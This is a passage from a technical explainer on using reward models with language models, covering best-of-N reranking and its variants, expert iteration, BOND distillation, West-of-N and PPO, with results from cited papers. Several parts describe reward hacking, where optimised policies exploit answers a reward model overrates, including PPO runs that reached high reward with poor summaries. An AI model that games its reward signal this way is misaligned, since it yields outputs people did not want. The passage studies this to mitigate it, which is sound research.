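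The winning answer's score also overstates its quality. On average, the score is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean while the quality is only 1.06 above, and the gap widens as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the item's value. In the example with normal distributions, quality still rises with N because the scorer is equally reliable on all answers. Real reward models are often less reliable on unusual, high-scoring answers, so quality can fall at large N.

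### UltraRM on AlpacaEval

Cui and colleagues tested best-of-N with UltraRM. For each prompt in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of user instructions, they sampled 16 answers from UltraLM-13B at a temperature of 1. GPT-4 then compared the answer UltraRM chose with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| N | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% |
| 2 | 84.6% |
| 16 | 91.5% |

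This is a large improvement for a method that requires no further training. The share of prompts that UltraLM-13B failed to win fell by almost two thirds, from 23.5% to 8.5%. More than half of the gain came from the second sample, and the next 14 samples together added seven percentage points.

There are two reasons to think the true gain was smaller. First, the starting win rate is low because a temperature of 1 is rather high for a single answer. The same model has a win rate of 80.7% in Cui and colleagues' main comparison, which used a temperature of 0.7. If that figure is comparable, lowering the temperature would have given about half of the gain that came from the second sample. Second, GPT-4 was both the labeller and the judge, which probably favoured UltraRM's choices.

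The experiment also used models from 2023, and text-davinci-003 is a very weak opponent by today's standards. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much reranking would add to a current model, but the formulas predict the same curve shape, steep at first and then flattening, for any policy.

### Answers the policy never samples

Best-of-N can only return an answer that the policy generates. If 1% of the policy's answers to a prompt are good, 16 samples will include a good one only 15% of the time, and 100 samples only 63% of the time. If the policy never gives a good answer, even a perfect reward model can't help. Reranking therefore works best on a policy that often answers well but not consistently.

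Gains also shrink as N grows when the policy regularly produces good answers. With a perfect scorer, going from one sample to two raises the win rate by 17 points, while going from 16 to 32 raises it by three. In the normal example, each fourfold increase in N adds less quality than the last and takes four times as many additional samples.

Choosing several times within an answer can get more from fewer samples. The policy generates a few candidates for the next block of text, keeps the best one and continues from there, so a single sample no longer needs both a good opening and a good ending. According to Beirami and colleagues, this usually reaches a similar balance of reward and KL divergence with an N about ten times smaller. However, it requires a scorer that can judge unfinished answers, and the standard reward model is trained only on complete ones.

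### How large N should be

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) worked out how the choice of N depends on the policy and the reward model in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They compare best-of-N with a better policy that it is meant to match. Their coverage measure, C, is higher the more rarely the original policy produces the better policy's answers. If the better policy always gives one particular answer, and the original gives it 1% of the time, then C = 100. The reward model's error, ε, is the root-mean-square difference between its scores and the true rewards on answers sampled from the original policy.

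Leaving out constants and logarithms, they proved that best-of-N's average reward falls short of the better policy's by at most about

C/N + ε√N.

The first term shrinks as N grows, because the samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows, because the reward model has more chances to choose an answer that it badly overrates. Even the N that best balances the two gives a guaranteed shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves one proportional to ε. Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of eight would therefore reduce best-of-N's guaranteed shortfall by a factor of four and the ideal method's by a factor of eight.

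Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, came to a more favourable conclusion by changing what they measured. (Block co-wrote both papers.) They use win rate instead of average reward, which they argue means little when all the labels are comparisons and nobody observes a true reward. They measure the reward model's error as the share of pairs of ordinary answers that it puts in the wrong order. Under these definitions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, so no other way of selecting from the policy's samples has a much better worst-case guarantee.

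The results differ because a rare answer with an extreme reward can greatly change an average but hardly affects a win rate. For chat assistants, win rate seems the better measure, and most experiments report it. Average reward is better when an occasional terrible answer would do serious harm, because a disastrous loss lowers the win rate no more than a narrow one.

Developers can't use either theory to choose N. Sriraman and Block's bound on the loss in win rate includes a term equal to N times the reward model's error. For a reward model that misorders 30% of pairs, that term is already above 1 at N = 4, and a win rate can't fall by more than 1. In the worst case, a reward model's mistakes are concentrated among its top-scoring answers. UltraRM's evidently were not, since it kept improving results up to N = 16. Developers therefore have to try several values of N on prompts where they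 can get independent judgements. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as N grows, which makes the search easier because there is at most one peak to find.

### Regularised and soft variants

Several variants try to limit the reward model's influence at large N. The simplest, from Sriraman and Block, samples N answers, ranks them by score and returns one at random from the top N/M, where M is a fixed number. With N = 64 and M = 8, it returns one of the eight best-scoring answers. By the reward model's scores, that answer beats a single sampled answer about 93% of the time, close to the rate for best-of-16. Raising N further gives a more precise estimate of the top eighth, but the method never becomes more selective than that, so its guarantee does not get worse. Developers still have to tune M, however, and Sriraman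 and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where N can be tuned.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that returns one of the N answers at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is a second temperature. For three answers with scores 2, 1.5 and 0, the probabilities are 57%, 35% and 8% at λ = 1, and 88%, 12% and almost zero at λ = 0.25. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N.

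As N grows, this rule approaches the policy with the best trade-off between average reward and KL divergence. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is meant to reach the same policy, so a developer can try different penalty strengths without training a new model for each. The difference between the rule's output distribution and that policy shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the speed depends heavily on λ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and N = 16, the paper's bound on the KL divergence between them is 0.09 at λ = 0.5 but over 300 at λ = 0.1, which is too large to be informative.

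Best-of-Poisson, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, gets close to the same ideal policy with only one setting. It is best-of-N with N drawn at random for each prompt, as one plus a Poisson-distributed number. If the scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average score.

Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, sets a score threshold for each prompt and never deliberately selects answers below it. Above the threshold, an answer's chance of selection rises in proportion to its score, rather than exponentially as in soft best-of-N, so the preference for high scores is gentler. They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a general-purpose reward model. As N increased, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while InferenceTimePessimism's rose and stayed up. This protection is useful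 to a developer who can't tune N. It seems to matter much less with tuning, and Sriraman and Block note that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than InferenceTimePessimism in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

Another approach is to subtract a penalty from the score. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) first tried a penalty based on KL divergence, as in reinforcement learning, and found that in most cases it was no better than plain best-of-N. It therefore favors answers similar to the policy's other samples, so an outlier needs a much higher score to be chosen. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) examines both versions. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead makes the reward estimates more pessimistic, without retraining the reward model.

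A developer with a few hundred independently judged prompts should probably start with ordinary best-of-N and a moderate N. The variants are more useful when N must be large, or when the prompts in use differ too much from the test prompts for a tuned N to be reliable.

### Reasoning models and test-time compute

Best-of-N is a form of test-time compute, the extra computation a model uses to answer a prompt after training. It samples several answers in parallel, whereas reasoning models mostly use the extra computation sequentially, writing a long chain of reasoning before the answer. The two methods can be combined by sampling several chains.

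In mathematics and code, where reward models are weakest, you often don't need one to choose among sampled answers. Unit tests can pick out a working program, and a majority vote can choose among numerical answers. Results that use tests still show how much best-of-N could gain from a very good scorer.

In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured this on a 7-billion-parameter coding model before and after reinforcement learning, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward.

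| Benchmark and model | Solved with 1 sample | Solved by at least one of 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, before | 21.1% | 54.1% |
| CodeContests, after | 25.7% | 51.6% |
| LiveCodeBench, before | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, after | 26.8% | 49.3% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model could solve over half of the problems in 128 attempts but only a fifth in one. Perfect selection among the 128 answers would therefore have improved accuracy far more than the training did. The training improved accuracy on single attempts but slightly reduced the share of problems solved in 128, because the model's answers became less varied. So the gains from reinforcement learning and best-of-N don't simply add up. A developer who plans to rerank a model's answers should test it at the intended N, since the model with the best single answers may not be the best one to rerank.

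Bagirov and colleagues also trained a model to maximize the highest reward among k samples, so that it learns to produce a good set of answers. This raised the highest reward by up to 3.7 percentage points over the other training methods they tested.

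## Fine-tuning on the answers the reward model selects

Developers can avoid having to rerank answers for every prompt by training the policy to give on its first try the kind of answer reranking would have chosen. The simplest version needs only best-of-N and ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

### Expert iteration

Expert iteration repeats a short loop:

1. Developers choose a batch of prompts.
2. The policy generates N answers to each prompt.
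3. The reward model scores the answers, and developers keep the top one for each prompt.
4. They fine-tune the policy on the kept answers, as if people had written them.
5. The new policy starts the next round.

Lambert warns that reusing every prompt from the SFT stage, which is the simplest choice, can cause some overfitting. He also says that the practical details are poorly documented. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) is an exception and gives full settings. Each round used 2,048 prompts and 32 answers per prompt, so the policy generated 65,536 answers to produce 2,048 training examples. The rounds continued until the reward levelled off. Best-of-16 reranking generates 15 extra answers per query, so sampling for one round takes about as much compute as the extra answers for 4,400 queries.

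If fine-tuning reproduced the distribution of winning answers perfectly, each round would multiply the effective N. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that taking the best of N from a policy that already matches best-of-N is the same as taking the best of N² from the original. Two rounds with N = 4 would therefore match best-of-16 using only eight samples per prompt. Real fine-tuning is less exact, and in AlpacaFarm, a 2023 simulation of the whole process, expert iteration gained less than reranking did. Repeated rounds also select more strongly for answers the reward model overrates, since two perfect rounds of best-of-32 would amount to best-of-1,024.

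Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes some problems that arise over several rounds of fine-tuning. The third version of the chat model learned only from samples of the second and became worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data, which it says fixed the problem, though it gives no figures. The best sampling temperature also changed during training, so a developer should retune it between rounds. For one of the later models, it was 1.2 to 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 answers.

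Only the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, generated answers for the reward model to choose from. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected answers, so they learned from a stronger model's output as well as from the reward model's choices. Nobody measured how much each contributed.

### What imitating the winners leaves out

In the 32-sample recipe, 97% of the answers are discarded before training. Fine-tuning makes the selected answers more likely, but it doesn't directly lower the probability of any particular bad answer. It also ignores the size of the scores, so an answer that barely beat 31 similar ones counts as much as one that was far better than the rest. If all 32 answers are wrong, fine-tuning still trains the policy on the highest-scoring one.

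Developers can filter out some of these weak winners. For Llama 3, Meta treated a fine-tuning example as high quality if its reward score was in the top quarter or if a Llama model gave it full marks, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The two signals often disagreed, and combining them found more of the good examples. (Reward scores for different prompts aren't strictly comparable, so a cutoff across prompts is a rough tool.)

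Answers selected by a reward model are not always better training data than the data a developer already has. *RS-DPO* (2024) reports results for Llama-2-7B on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. In one comparison, rejection sampling scored 4.84 and training on the dataset's original annotations scored 5.26. In another, rejection sampling scored 5.15 or 5.23, depending on the reward model, and training on the original annotations scored 5.14.

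### Best-of-N distillation

Best-of-N distillation explicitly trains the policy to match π_BoN, the distribution of answers that best-of-N produces. When ties are negligible, best-of-N multiplies the reference model's probability for an answer y by N × F(y)^(N−1), where F(y) is the share of the reference model's answers to the prompt that score no higher than y. Sessa and colleagues train the policy π to minimise D(π ‖ π_BoN), where D measures the difference between two distributions. D can be the KL divergence, which isn't symmetric, and its two directions lead to different kinds of training.

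The forward KL divergence, KL(π_BoN ‖ π), is an average over the answers best-of-N returns. Minimising it is the same as supervised fine-tuning on those answers, so a round of expert iteration is a special case of distillation. The divergence increases when the policy gives too little probability to any kind of answer that best-of-N returns, so minimising it tends to leave the policy's distribution too spread out.

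The backward direction, KL(π ‖ π_BoN), is an average over the policy's own answers, so it penalises the policy for producing answers that best-of-N would rarely return. Minimising it is equivalent to reinforcement learning with reward log F(y) and a KL penalty of strength 1/(N − 1), so a larger N means a weaker penalty.

This reward provides much of what expert iteration lacks. An answer at the 1st percentile gets −4.6, a median answer −0.69 and the best answer 0. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median raises the reward over five times as much as moving from the median to the best, so the reward mainly discourages bad answers. It also depends only on rank, so an answer with an unusually high score gets hardly more reward than other top answers. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward hacking less likely.

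In tests on one-sentence news summaries with N = 8, an equal mix of the forward and backward directions brought the policy close to best-of-N by both measures and raised the reward percentiles about as much as the backward direction alone. The forward direction alone did clearly worse, which is fairly direct evidence that imitating the winning answers wastes information.

J-BOND, the practical version of BOND, needs only three samples per prompt, one from the policy and two from an anchor whose weights are a slowly moving average of the policy's past weights. The policy learns to imitate the better of the two anchor answers. Its own answer gets a reward of −log 16, or about −2.77, if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. A median answer loses to both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −0.69, the same as log F(y) at the median. Because the anchor keeps moving,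 the policy is always trained toward the best of two answers from a slightly better model, so there is no need to choose a large N in advance.

On Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached a higher reward for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did at any of four penalty strengths. The reward is the score from the reward model used in training, so this comparison measures how efficiently each method optimises that score, not whether people preferred J-BOND's answers.

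### Turning scores into new preference pairs

Another way to use the rejected answers is to pair them with the winners. The policy generates N answers, the reward model picks the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and these become the preferred and rejected answers in a new preference pair. Developers can train the policy on such pairs with DPO. They can also use them to retrain the reward model, as Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, did. (The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N".)

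A reward model can improve by learning from its own labels if it trains only on the easy cases. It makes most of its mistakes on pairs of similar quality, while the best and worst of 64 answers usually differ a lot. Pace and colleagues prove that if the labelling model's predicted preference probabilities are never off by more than ε, the chance that a pair has the right label approaches a value of at least 1 − 2ε as the number of answers, N, grows. For ε = 0.1, that is 80%. The assumption is strong because it has to hold even for the strange answers that reward models tend to misjudge, but Pace and colleagues saw no decline in label quality up to N = 64.

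In their main experiments, they first trained a model on half of a human preference dataset. This model compared two answers at a time, which is more accurate than scoring them separately, and chose the best and worst of 64 answers through an elimination tournament. They then trained an ordinary reward model on an equal mix of human pairs and these new best-and-worst pairs. The table gives results for summaries of Reddit posts. The win rate is how often a separate judge, trained on other human preferences, rated the best of 64 answers picked by each reward model higher than a single answer from the SFT model.

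| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus self-labelled pairs with N = 2 | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best and random answers | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best and worst answers | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Self-labelling with N = 2 made results slightly worse, which fits the explanation about close pairs. With best and worst answers, the share of prompts on which best-of-64 failed to win fell by about a third. Across the study, the gains were similar to or larger than those from adding the other half of the human labels. A large part of the advantage is probably that West-of-N's pairs come from the policy itself, while the human labels compare answers from other sources. The row for best and random answers supports this, because the reward model got better at choosing among the policy's answers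 even though its accuracy on the old human pairs fell.

West-of-N also improved reward models that were first trained on labels from a stronger model, either PaLM 2 or GPT-4 (the UltraFeedback ratings). Starting from PaLM 2's labels worked about as well as starting from human labels. A developer can therefore buy a limited number of labels from a strong model and extend them to the policy's own answers by sampling, without buying more. The gains were smaller when the first reward model was less accurate, as on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

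I would be careful about one comparison, though.

Pace and colleagues found that West-of-N helped more than adding PaLM 2's labels to the human ones, but PaLM 2 had labelled the dataset's existing answers. The experiment doesn't show whether West-of-N beats having the strong model label the policy's own answers, which many developers could now afford.

Pairing best with worst also stretches the reward scale. By Pukdee and colleagues' theory, the learned score for large N is close to

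r(x, y) = (N − 1) log(F(y) / (1 − F(y))) + constant.

With N = 4, this formula gives a score gap of 6.6 between answers at the 90th and 50th percentiles, compared with 1.8 when the rejected answer is drawn at random. This stretching does no harm in reranking, which uses only the order of the scores, but it could matter in reinforcement learning, which also uses their size. Mixing in ordinary pairs, as Pace and colleagues did, should reduce the stretching.

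### Training for the best of k answers

Distillation is meant to make best-of-N unnecessary. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts it with the opposite approach, which keeps best-of-N in use and trains the policy to work well with it. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of one answer, E[r(x, y)]. Max@k training maximises the average of the highest reward among k answers:

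E[max(r(x, y₁), …, r(x, y_k))].

Maximising the average reward and maximising the best reward among k answers (max@k) can favour different policies. Suppose policy A always gives an answer worth 0.6, while policy B gives one worth 1 with probability 30% and one worth 0.2 otherwise. A has the better average, 0.6 against 0.44, but the best of four answers is worth 0.81 on average from B and still 0.6 from A. Max@k training can therefore favour a policy that gives more bad answers if it also has a better chance of giving an excellent one.

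Ordinary training and max@k training give credit to different answers. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Ordinary training compares each with the average, 0.475, and makes the first two more likely. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) describes a common form of max@k training in which only the top answer gets credit, equal to its lead over the second, here 0.2. The answer that scored 0.7 gets no credit because the group's maximum would be the same without it. With pass-or-fail rewards, the lead is zero whenever two or more answers pass, so the policy learns nothing from that group.

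Bagirov and colleagues get more from each batch by generating more than k answers and averaging over every possible group of k. After their max@k training, the best of 128 answers to CodeContests problems passed 71.8% of the tests on average, compared with 71.0% before training and 70.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning with similar settings. A single answer passed 37.0%, compared with 31.7% before training and 40.1% after ordinary training. Compared with ordinary training, max@k training therefore scored about three points lower on single answers and less than two points higher on the best of 128. On LiveCodeBench, four passes of ordinary training through the data beat one pass of max@k training even on the best of 128 (62.7% against 61.6%). The comparison is unequal, but it suggests that the objective matters less than one might expect.

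Those rewards came from unit tests. With a learned reward model, max@k training could encourage the rare answers that the reward model overrates. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) used learned reward models in *InfAlign*. They converted each score to its percentile among the reference model's answers to the same prompt, transformed the percentiles to suit how the policy would be used, and then ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This improved win rates by 3 to 8% over other methods, both for best-of-N and for the reverse case, in which an attacker looks for the worst of N answers. Using the logarithm of the percentile as the reward gives the same objective as best-of-N distillation, so the two approaches differ mainly in the transformation.

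Mahajan and colleagues train k policies that each contribute one answer. The policies share one language model and differ only in small sets of added weights. On Sudoku puzzles, the share with at least one correct answer in five rose from 74.2% to 80.3%, and giving a single policy five times as many added weights did not help. All five policies solved the same puzzle 6% of the time, while exactly one solved it 44% of the time. A user would therefore need a very reliable scorer to pick out the correct answer, which is easy to get for Sudoku but hard for open-ended questions.

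### Which released models used these methods

Meta used expert iteration for both Llama 2 and Llama 3. It used this method alone for Llama 2 through the fourth version, then added PPO. For Llama 3, the policy usually generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and the reward model selected one for fine-tuning. Each of six rounds ended with DPO on human-labelled pairs rather than pairs the reward model had selected. Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

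Google DeepMind used distillation in its Gemma models. *Gemma* (2024) mentions only a "novel reinforcement learning algorithm", but Sessa and colleagues say that Gemma 1.1 was trained with J-BOND. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a similar algorithm with a reward model about ten times larger than the policy. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists an improved version of BOND, along with rewards from running code and checking mathematical answers.

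None of these reports describes a reward model trained on a stronger model's preferences. The Llama reward models were trained mostly or entirely on human annotations, and the first and third Gemma reports also cite human feedback. *Gemma 2* doesn't identify who labelled its preference data. These models are good evidence that selection and distillation work at scale, but the evidence for using a stronger model's labels comes from smaller experiments such as West-of-N. The stronger model in Gemma 2 was instead used to write most of the answers for supervised fine-tuning.

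## PPO: training the policy against the reward model

Expert iteration uses the reward model's scores only to decide which answers become training examples. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI introduced in 2017 for games and simulated robots, trains on the scores themselves. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an update makes higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The updated policy then answers the next batch.

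### The objective and its ideal solution

PPO searches for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the SFT model and E is the average over prompts x and answers y sampled from π. The number β is the price of moving away from the SFT model. At β = 0.5, a change that adds 1 to the KL divergence has to raise the average reward by more than 0.5 to be worth making.

This objective has an exact solution:

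π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The solution, π*, multiplies each answer's probability under the SFT model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. For any policy π, the objective on a given prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

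Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The SFT model gives A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1, and β is 0.5. Multiplying each probability by e^(reward/β) gives 0.9 × e^0 = 0.9 for A and 0.1 × e^2 ≈ 0.74 for B. Dividing both by their sum gives about 55% for A and 45% for B, so the ideal policy still gives the lower-scoring answer slightly more often. Always giving B would raise the average reward to 1, but the KL penalty would be 1.15, so the objective would be −0.15, compared with 0.25 for the ideal policy and 0.10 for the unchanged SFT model. Lowering β to 0.25 raises B's share under the ideal policy to 86%, and lowering it to 0.1 raises B's share above 99.9%.

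Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change π*, because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor. But doubling every score doubles the gaps between scores, which has the same effect on π* as halving β. A new reward model therefore usually needs a new β for PPO, whereas reranking needs no adjustment.

Developers can't compute π* directly, because Z(x) sums over every possible text. Soft best-of-N approximates π* by reweighting a few samples for each query, while PPO does so by changing the policy's weights.

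### One PPO update

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts and published all of their settings. Their preference labels came from people, but the procedure is the same when a stronger model supplies them. One round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes one summary for each of 512 posts, at a temperature of 0.7.
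2. The reward model gives each summary a single score, at its last token.
3. The program subtracts a KL penalty at every token.
4. A value model estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the summary, and the difference between this estimate and what followed is the token's advantage.
5. The policy takes four gradient steps on the batch, which raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lower it for tokens with negative ones. The value model learns from the same batch.

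The researchers repeated this until the policy had written a million summaries, which took about 2,000 rounds. They had 116,722 posts, so the policy summarised each one eight or nine times.

The penalty at each token is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the token and the SFT model's. This study uses β = 0.05, so if the policy gives a token a 30% chance and the SFT model gives it 20%, the penalty is 0.05 × log 1.5, or about 0.02. A token that the policy has made less likely gets a small bonus instead. The sum of these amounts over each answer, averaged over many answers, equals β times the KL divergence.

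PPO needs the value model because scores for different prompts aren't comparable. The value model is another language model that outputs a single number, and Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues initialized it from the reward model. Suppose it predicts a total reward of 0.8 just before a certain token and 1.1 just after it, and the KL penalty on the token is 0.02. One estimate of the token's advantage is then 1.1 − 0.02 − 0.8 = 0.28. If the rewards from that token to the end of the summary add up to 1.5, another estimate is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. The first estimate varies less between samples but includes the value model's errors, while the second uses the actual rewards but is also affected by the random sampling of every later token. PPO blends the two with a setting called λ, where 0 gives the first estimate and 1 gives the second, so the value of 0.95 used here relies mostly on actual rewards.

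Taking several gradient steps on one batch saves sampling, but after the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO therefore tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the batch. For a token with advantage A, it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2, the advantage is 0.5 and the token has become 30% more likely, so ρ is 1.3. The first term is 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, the second is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.60, and PPO uses the smaller, 0.60. Making the token even more likely would leave this value at 0.60, so the gradient is zero and the token has no further effect on the step.

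Clipping stops an update only when the token's probability has already moved far enough in the direction the advantage favors. If the same token had an advantage of −0.5, the unclipped term would be −0.65 and the clipped term −0.60. PPO takes the minimum, −0.65, so the update would still lower the token's probability.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, but thousands of small clipped steps can still take it far from the SFT model. The KL penalty limits that total distance.

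### Why PPO is difficult to run

A PPO run usually needs four models. The policy and the value model are trained, while the SFT model and the reward model stay fixed. For policies with 6.9 billion parameters, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues used eight H100 GPUs and still had to move the two fixed models to CPU memory.

They also list more than 20 details that affect whether training works. For example, developers have to turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same policy gives a token different probabilities on different passes, so ρ isn't 1 even before the first update. Developers also have to handle unfinished answers, because the reward model learned to score only the special token that ends an answer. Its output is meaningless for a summary that reaches the length limit without producing that token, so the researchers gave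 such summaries a fixed score of −1.

Successful PPO training visibly changes the policy's answers. In one example, the models summarized a post by a Reddit user who had developed feelings for a friend while in a five-year relationship. The SFT model's summary mentioned only the feelings for the friend, and the reward model scored it at −3.4. After PPO, the summary was longer and in clipped notes, and it covered the relationship, the other person and the question of what to do. It scored 2.9, compared with −1.7 for the human-written summary. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. However, two runs with a smaller policy reached high rewards with summaries that did very badly under the same judge.

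### What PPO can do that reranking can't

Best-of-N can raise an answer's probability at most N-fold, but the KL-regularised objective has no such limit. Suppose an answer has probability 0.1% and scores 0.5 above all the others. With β = 0.05, the policy that maximises this objective gives that answer 96% of the time, compared with 1.6% for best-of-16.

PPO approaches this over many rounds, each sampling from a slightly better policy than the last. Suppose 2% of answers at first show a useful habit, such as mentioning an exception to a rule, and each round makes the habit 20% more common. It would appear in 12% of answers after 10 rounds and 77% after 20, though in practice growth would slow towards the end.

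The policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so it can learn the habit on some prompts and use it on others. This matters because training includes only a few answers to each prompt, so PPO would almost never sample a particular one-in-a-thousand answer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical review, gives this kind of exploration as a reason reinforcement learning improves on supervised fine-tuning, because the policy can find good answers that aren't in the example data.

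However, PPO can't reinforce a behaviour that never appears in its samples, because that behaviour never gets a reward. In Bagirov and colleagues' coding experiments, for example, most of the gain from reinforcement learning seems to have come from answers the model could already give.

PPO also learns from the answers that expert iteration discards, because negative advantages make bad answers less likely. It also changes the policy more when the advantage is larger.

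After training, the policy needs only one sample per query and no reward model.

### UltraLM-13B-PPO

The PPO experiment with UltraRM is one of the clearest examples of using a stronger model's labels to train a better policy. Cui and colleagues trained UltraLM-13B for 80 iterations on prompts from UltraFeedback. In each iteration, the policy generated 512 answers, and the researchers updated it in mini-batches of 64. The total was 40,960 answers, fewer than the number of prompts in the dataset. Best-of-16 would generate about that many extra answers for 2,700 queries.

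GPT-4 judged the results on three sets of chat prompts. The comparison model was text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval and the stronger GPT-3.5 Turbo on the other two.

| Benchmark | UltraLM-13B: win / tie / loss | After PPO: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 80.7% / – / – | 86.3% / – / – |
| Evol-Instruct | 39.9% / 14.7% / 45.4% | 57.8% / 10.1% / 32.1% |
| UltraChat | 38.2% / 34.8% / 27.0% | 64.9% / 15.6% / 19.5% |
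| Average win rate | 52.9% | 69.7% |

The average win rate rose by almost 17 points, which put this 13-billion-parameter model slightly ahead of Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model (67.7%). Part of the increase came from ties that turned into wins, especially on UltraChat. If a tie counts as half a win, the average rose by about 13 points, from 61% to 74%, which is still a large gain for a run of this size.

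As in the reranking test, GPT-4's preferences probably account for some of the gain. Cui and colleagues checked this with Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from another company, and with three students, on 266 pairs where at least two of the students agreed. The average win rate was 67.3% according to GPT-4, 76.1% according to Claude and 64.3% according to the students. The GPT-4 and student averages are close, but the two differed widely on some datasets. The students gave the model 46% wins on UltraChat, compared with 61% from GPT-4, and 68% on Evol-Instruct, compared with 57% from GPT-4. The table doesn't include human judgements of UltraLM before PPO, so although people liked the trained model, we can't tell how much PPO contributed.

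PPO had much less effect on what the model could do. The model's average score on 11 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning rose from 63.3% to 64.3%. The largest gains, just under three points each, were on a test of everyday situations and a test of factual questions. Its score on a set of yes-or-no questions fell by 1.5 points. The model remained behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on mathematics and code, perhaps because UltraFeedback contains little of either. PPO seems to have mainly taught the model to present and use its existing knowledge in ways that the judges preferred.

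### Starling-7B

In November 2023, Zhu, Frick and colleagues at Berkeley released *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, another model trained on GPT-4's preferences. They started from OpenChat 3.5, an open 7-billion-parameter model that already did well on chat benchmarks. GPT-4 ranked the answers in the Nectar dataset, which has about 183,000 rows according to its Hugging Face page. The first reward model, *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, started from Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model.

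Rankings need a slightly different loss from pairs. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of each choice is e^r for the chosen answer divided by the sum of e^r over the answers still available. With two answers, the loss is the same as the pairwise loss.

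| Test | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling-7B-alpha |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.81 | 8.09 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 88.5% | 92.0% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 64.3% | 63.9% |

As with UltraLM, the policy improved on chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4, and its score on a knowledge test barely changed. The gains were smaller than UltraLM's, but OpenChat had less room to improve on AlpacaEval.

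The first Starling isn't evidence about PPO, because the researchers trained it with another reinforcement learning algorithm, advantage-induced policy alignment. They switched to PPO for *Starling-LM-7B-beta* and used a new reward model, *Starling-RM-34B*, with almost five times as many parameters as the policy. Its average accuracy on three preference tests was 76.7%, compared with 73.8% for the old reward model. The beta model scored 8.12 on MT-Bench, only 0.03 more than the first version. It also started from a newer version of OpenChat, so the effects of PPO, the larger reward model and the better starting point can't be separated. Zhu and colleagues warn that the larger reward model probably shares GPT-4's preference for long answers and certain formats.

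### REINFORCE and RLOO

Much of PPO's complexity comes from the value model and the clipping, and several later algorithms remove one or both. REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, treats the whole answer as one action. Its update is proportional to

(R(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y | x),

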